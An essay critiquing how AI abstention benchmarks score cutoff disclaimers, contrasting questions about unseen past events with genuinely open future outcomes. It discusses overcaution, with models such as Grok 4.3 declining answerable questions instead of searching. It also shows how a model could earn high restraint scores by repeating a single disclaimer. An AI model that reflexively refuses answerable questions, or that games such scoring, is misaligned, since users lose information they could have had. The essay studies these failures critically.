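Researchers have collected questions that nobody can answer and questions about events that a model missed, but mostly in separate sets. According to *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, the SelfAware dataset by Yin and colleagues covers subjective or speculative questions and ones without a scientific consensus. The paper's own set, EHQ-3000, includes questions about events after a model's cutoff, all of which have definite answers. A model could do well on each set by learning the style of its questions, without comparing a date with the present.

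Aggarwal's prompts don't require that comparison either. A question about the price "30 days from now" announces that its outcome is open, whatever date stands at the top of the prompt. A small change would make the date matter. The question could be whether Bitcoin's closing price on 15 March 2026 is higher than on 13 February 2026, in the same words each time, with a different present date:

| Date in the prompt | Case | Right action |
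|---|---|---|
| 13 February 2026 | Open outcome | Decline |
| 1 April 2026 | Unseen event | Search |

For a model whose training data end before February, the two prompts differ only in their date. A model that ignored the date would choose the same action for both and be wrong on one. Grok 4.3 declined more of Aggarwal's unknowable questions than any other model and never searched. If it also declined on 1 April, it would wrongly tell the client that the price could not be known, when anyone could look it up.

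## How benchmarks score disclaimers about unseen and future events

Suppose two people use GPT-6 Astra without web search in October 2026. One asks who won the women's singles at Wimbledon in 2026, and the other asks who will win in 2027. Both get the reply "As of my last update I have no information on this." The reply is true both times, but it doesn't indicate that the first user can look up the winner or that the second has to wait.

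A benchmark can detect a model that replies this way only if it includes both kinds of question and its scoring depends on the reason the model gives. Of the benchmarks below, only AbstentionBench includes both kinds, and its scoring does not depend on the reason.

### Questions about the future in the 2023 datasets

Two datasets from 2023 collected "known unknowns", questions that people recognise as having no definite answer. For the first, SelfAware, Yin, Sun and colleagues (*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, 2023) gathered questions from websites such as Quora and kept 1,032 that three analysts all judged unanswerable. In a random sample of 100 of these, 15 percent were about imagined futures, such as the fastest form of transport in 2050. The analysts could use search engines, so they should have excluded questions about recent events. The set therefore includes questions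 about outcomes that are still open, but probably none about events that a model missed.

For future events, Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge of Knowledge*, paid crowd workers to write 3,437 questions without definite answers. They labelled 659 of these "future unknown", meaning that the questions ask about a future nobody can know. One example asks for the top-performing stock in ten years, which is a question about the future whenever it is asked. An example in the instructions to the workers asks for the top-performing stock of 2030. By 2031 that will be a question about an unseen event, and the label "future unknown" will be wrong.

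Both teams scored replies by comparing them with a list of stock expressions of uncertainty, using a program that rates how close two sentences are in meaning. Yin and colleagues used 16 such sentences, none of which mentions a training cutoff. The cutoff reply above would probably pass both tests, because "I have no information on this" is close to a plain "I don't know". Neither method checks whether the stated reason fits the question.

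Amayuelas and colleagues did use reasons when they fine-tuned Llama 2. The training answers to unknown questions continued "The question may be unknown because", followed by an explanation, and the researchers tested whether the trained models could name the right category. The six categories include the future, unsolved problems and false assumptions, but not events after the end of the training data. A model trained this way has learned a reason for not knowing the result of next year's final, but not for missing the result of a final played after its training data ended.

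### One verdict for every kind of abstention

The 659 future questions reappear in a larger benchmark. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, brought together 20 datasets and sorted the questions into six scenarios in which a model should abstain. Two of them concern time:

- **Stale:** questions about recent events, for which the answer in the training data may be out of date. One source is FreshQA, a collection of questions about current affairs that its makers keep updating.
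- **Answer unknown:** questions with no documented and generally accepted answer. The future questions belong here, along with unsolved problems in science.

The benchmark therefore reports results for unseen events and open outcomes separately, but it marks replies to both in the same way. One judge, Llama 3.1 8B, reads every reply with the same instructions and gives a one-word verdict on whether the model abstained. The instructions describe seven kinds of abstention, two of which concern time. For unanswerable questions, a reply counts as abstention if it acknowledges that the answer is unknown or outside the model's knowledge. For questions whose answer changes over time, a reply counts if it mentions that the model lacks real-time updates, or if it gives an approximate answer with a disclaimer about the model's cutoff.

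The first rule covers both Wimbledon questions, since the 2027 winner is unknown and the 2026 winner is outside the model's knowledge. The judge therefore does not have to decide which rule applies, and the same cutoff disclaimer passes in both cases.

The instructions say a reply should "ideally" point to the source of the uncertainty, but a yes-or-no verdict leaves no way to reward this. They also say the answer's accuracy does not affect the verdict. The judge sees a label for whether the model was supposed to abstain, which could bias it towards a "yes" in doubtful cases, although the instructions warn that this label can be wrong.

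The judge might also accept a false reason for abstaining. If a model replies to the question about 2026 that the tournament has not been played yet, it makes the same mistake the Bing chatbot made about *Avatar*. But under the rule for false premises, a reply that challenges an assumption in the question counts as abstaining, so the judge would probably accept it. A model that told users to look up the 2027 result and wait for the 2026 one could therefore score as well as a model that did the reverse.

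Kirichenko and colleagues give two replies from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B in which the model's reason for not answering fits the question. Asked which country will host the 2050 Olympics, the model said that nobody had chosen the host yet and that the International Olympic Committee usually decides several years ahead. Asked for the current audience score of a television series, it mentioned its last update and lack of live access, and recommended the website that publishes the score. They chose these replies as examples of success, however, so the replies can't show how often the model's reasons fit the question. The benchmark's score can't show this either. Llama 3.1 8B, which they both tested and used as the judge, abstained on 95 percent of the stale questions that called for abstention and 79 percent of those with unknown answers. A model could get those figures either by understanding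 the difference between the two kinds of question or by repeating a single sentence.

### Which cutoff, and which today?

The labels for stale questions depend on dates that may not match every tested model's training cutoff. Kirichenko and colleagues compared the FreshQA answers of 28 October 2024 with those of 18 December 2024, which fall on either side of the latest training cutoff among their models. They counted abstaining as correct if an answer had changed between those dates, and answering as correct if it had not.

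This is unfair to models with earlier cutoffs. Llama 3.1's training data end in December 2023. If an answer changed in the spring of 2024 and then stayed the same, the benchmark requires Llama to give the new answer. A cutoff disclaimer would be the right reply, but it would be scored as excessive abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues report that a series of further training steps made the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 abstain more often on stale questions that, by the benchmark's scoring, it should have answered. Some of those abstentions may have reflected good judgement about its cutoff.

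The date in the prompt is also a problem. Kirichenko and colleagues used each open model's default chat template, and Zahran and colleagues found that the Llama 3.1 template gives the current date as 26 July 2024 by default. If it did so in these tests, a change in November 2024 was still in the future according to the prompt, and "that has not happened yet" would have been a sensible reply.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tried a system prompt that encourages abstention, and it raised abstention without much loss on questions that have answers. The prompt states that the model's knowledge was last updated in December 2023 and tells it to answer as a well-informed person from that month would when talking to someone from "the above date". The prompt contains no other date, so a model that follows it closely would assume that the user is living in December 2023 and that every later event is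 in the future. The score would not reveal this, because the judge accepts either reason for abstaining.

### Events after the cutoff in EHQ-3000

EHQ-3000, the benchmark in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, has 3,000 questions in four equal categories. One category covers events after the models' cutoffs, with its 750 questions spread evenly over politics, science and technology, sport, world events and economics. All the events happened after the latest cutoff among the tested models. DeepSeek V4 has no exact published cutoff, so the researchers assumed a cutoff no later than 31 January 2026 and used only events after that date. They collected the replies in the first days of August 2026. All 750 questions are therefore about unseen events rather than open outcomes.

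A program with fixed rules, and no language model, gives each reply one of four labels: abstain, hedge, confident and correct, or confident and wrong. "Confident" here means only that the reply has no qualification. Three scores follow from the labels:

- **Restraint** is the share of replies that abstain or hedge.
- **Avoiding falsehood** is 1 minus the share of confident wrong replies.
- **Calibration** measures how well the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, counting only the confident replies.

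The composite score weights these at 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25. Across all four categories and 14 models, it ranged from 0.31 for GPT-4o mini to 0.81 for Claude Sonnet 5.

The formula does not depend on why a model abstains. If a model gives the cutoff reply to 749 of the 750 questions about events and answers the remaining one wrongly with full confidence, its restraint and its avoidance of falsehood are both 0.9987, its calibration is 0, and its composite for the category is 0.75. If it gets that one answer right, the composite is 0.9996. If it never answers, calibration is undefined, and so is the composite. The scores would be the same if the model replaced each cutoff reply with a claim that the event had not happened yet, provided the program recognised those claims as abstentions.

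Hedging earns the same credit as abstaining. If asked who holds the Wimbledon title, a model with older data might reply "As of my last update, the champion is Iga Świątek". The scoring rules count a qualified answer as a hedge, so this outdated answer should get the same credit as advising the user to look up the result. The disclaimer warns the user, but a reader in a hurry will come away with the wrong name.

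About 4.8 percent of replies on events after the cutoff, roughly 500 out of 10,500, were confident and correct. A model could have guessed these answers from schedules or trends, or some of its data may run later than its developer says. The average composite score for events after the cutoff fell between the lowest, 0.395 for obscure facts, and the highest, 0.679 for documents with a missing value.

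Models that scored higher on events after the cutoff also tended to score higher on invented people, places and works, with a correlation of 0.95. Neither kind of question has an answer in the training data, so a good sense of what the data contain could explain the correlation, but a general habit of disclaiming could explain it equally well. The researchers acknowledge that they have no matching questions about events before the cutoff, and that restraint may reflect recognition of the limit, too much refusal, or both.

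They did run such a check on the document category. Each question there asks for a value they had blanked out of a short document, and they asked it again with the value restored. In 95.8 percent of 3,624 pairs, the models declined to answer when the value was missing and gave it correctly when it was there. A model that always declined would have failed every pair. For events, the equivalent would be a pair like the two dated Bitcoin questions described earlier.

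Nobody can recover the reasons from the labels afterwards either. Two people independently labelled a sample of 560 replies and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.913 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The program's agreement with the final human labels was only 0.414, and it was particularly poor at recognising hedges. Its agreement rose to 0.667 when it only had to separate restraint from answering. On average, it understated the models' restraint by about 0.14.

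*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* also credits Amayuelas and colleagues with showing that models fail to hedge on events near their cutoff. The 2024 revision of their study does not support this. Its experiments test whether models can separate known from unknown questions, how much fine-tuning helps, and whether fine-tuned models do better when several debate an answer. None of the experiments sorts questions by distance from a cutoff, and the known questions come from older general-knowledge datasets. Unless the first version included a test that the team later dropped, the attribution is wrong, and evidence for overconfidence near the cutoff must come from other sources, such as the seven quarters for which Llama 3.3 kept claiming knowledge in FinDendro.

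### Asking models for the reason

A benchmark could instead make models name the source of their uncertainty. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) did this with 650 questions that a model could not answer as they stood. Some lacked a document that contained the answer, some were ambiguous, and some were too hard for the model. Depending on the source, the model had to choose to search for documents, ask the user to clarify, or reason for longer.

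The models mostly blamed the question. The table shows how often three of them recognised each source when it was the real one.

| Model | Missing document | Ambiguous question | Lack of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19% | 76% | 20% |
| Llama 3 70B | 12% | 97% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10% | 94% | 10% |

Since 250 of the 650 questions were ambiguous, a model that always blamed ambiguity would have been right 38 percent of the time. Llama 3 70B was right 41 percent of the time, and the best model, Qwen2.5 72B, 55 percent. These models are from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

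The missing-document questions resemble unseen events, because in both cases a search would supply the answer. In the table, the models chose to search in at most a fifth of the missing-document cases. The set-up may have discouraged searching, since some documents were irrelevant to the question. In one example, a user wants a yoga class in New York, the documents describe classes in London, and the model asks whether the user means London. Still, the result is a reason not to take a chatbot's explanation at face value, since it may be repeating a familiar phrase when it cites its training cutoff.

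Liu and colleagues give the weather in 2050 as an example of a question about an open outcome, to which "I do not know" is the right reply. But their 650 test questions include none of this kind, only ones that searching could help answer.

A finer marking scheme would also have to rely on models' choice of words. English speakers use "must have been played" for an inference about the past and "should be played" for an expectation about the future. Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025), in *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, used controlled stories to test whether models know which of these expressions suits the strength of the evidence. They found that the models' performance was limited and not robust, and concluded that the uncertainty models express in words is not always reliable. A judge could therefore be wrong to infer from "should" that a model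 took an event to be in the future. What the model does next, such as whether it searches, would be better evidence.

The table shows how the reply "As of my last update I have no information on this" would score under each set of rules. In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, missing documents stand in for unseen events.

| Rules | Unseen event | Open outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | No such questions | Probably passes |
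| Amayuelas and colleagues | No such questions | Probably passes |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | Passes | Passes |
| EHQ-3000 | Full marks for restraint | No such questions |
| Liu and colleagues | Fails, as it chooses no remedy | No such questions |

### For and against one disclaimer for both cases

There is a good case for the uniform disclaimer when the model does not know the date. For the 2026 Wimbledon final, "it has not been played yet" was true only until 11 July, and "somebody has won" was true only from then on. The disclaimer is true whenever anyone uses the model, so it can't lead to the kind of argument that Bing's chatbot had with its user.

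It can also make sense for benchmarks to ignore the reason a model gives for abstaining. The most harmful reply to a question about an unseen event is often an invented answer, and giving a mark for abstaining rewards models that avoid this. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* gives the example of a model that admits it lacks reliable information about a drug interaction, which is safer than one that makes up a dose. Grading reasons would also probably add errors, because automatic graders already make mistakes when they judge only whether a model abstained. The judge in AbstentionBench agreed with human labels 88 percent of the time.

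The defence of a uniform disclaimer fails when the prompt contains the date, as it does in Anthropic's own apps. The model could then tell that the 2026 final has been played and the 2027 final has not, but the disclaimer leaves this out. Some users will search for a 2027 champion who does not exist yet, and others will assume that the 2026 result is not out.

Even without knowing the current date, a model can usually give a better answer than a disclaimer. It can use the event's schedule to give a conditional reply, such as "If it is later than mid-July 2026, the final has probably been played and any sports site will have the result. If not, nobody knows yet." This is as safe as the disclaimer and tells the user what to do in each case. For distant events, the model hardly needs the condition. Few people will still be using Qwen 2.5 when the Olympic Committee picks a host for 2050, so the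 model was safe in saying that nobody had chosen one, even without knowing the date.

Liu and colleagues make a related objection to "I don't know" as an all-purpose reply. It is right for questions that nobody can answer, but on other questions the model misses the chance to find the answer. This matters most when the model has a search tool, because a disclaimer about lacking live access is then both unhelpful and false. Benchmarks that accept such disclaimers give developers little reason to train models to stop using them. EHQ-3000 switches search off, and AbstentionBench marks only whether the model abstained, so neither can reward a model that looks up the 2026 champion but doesn't search for the next one.
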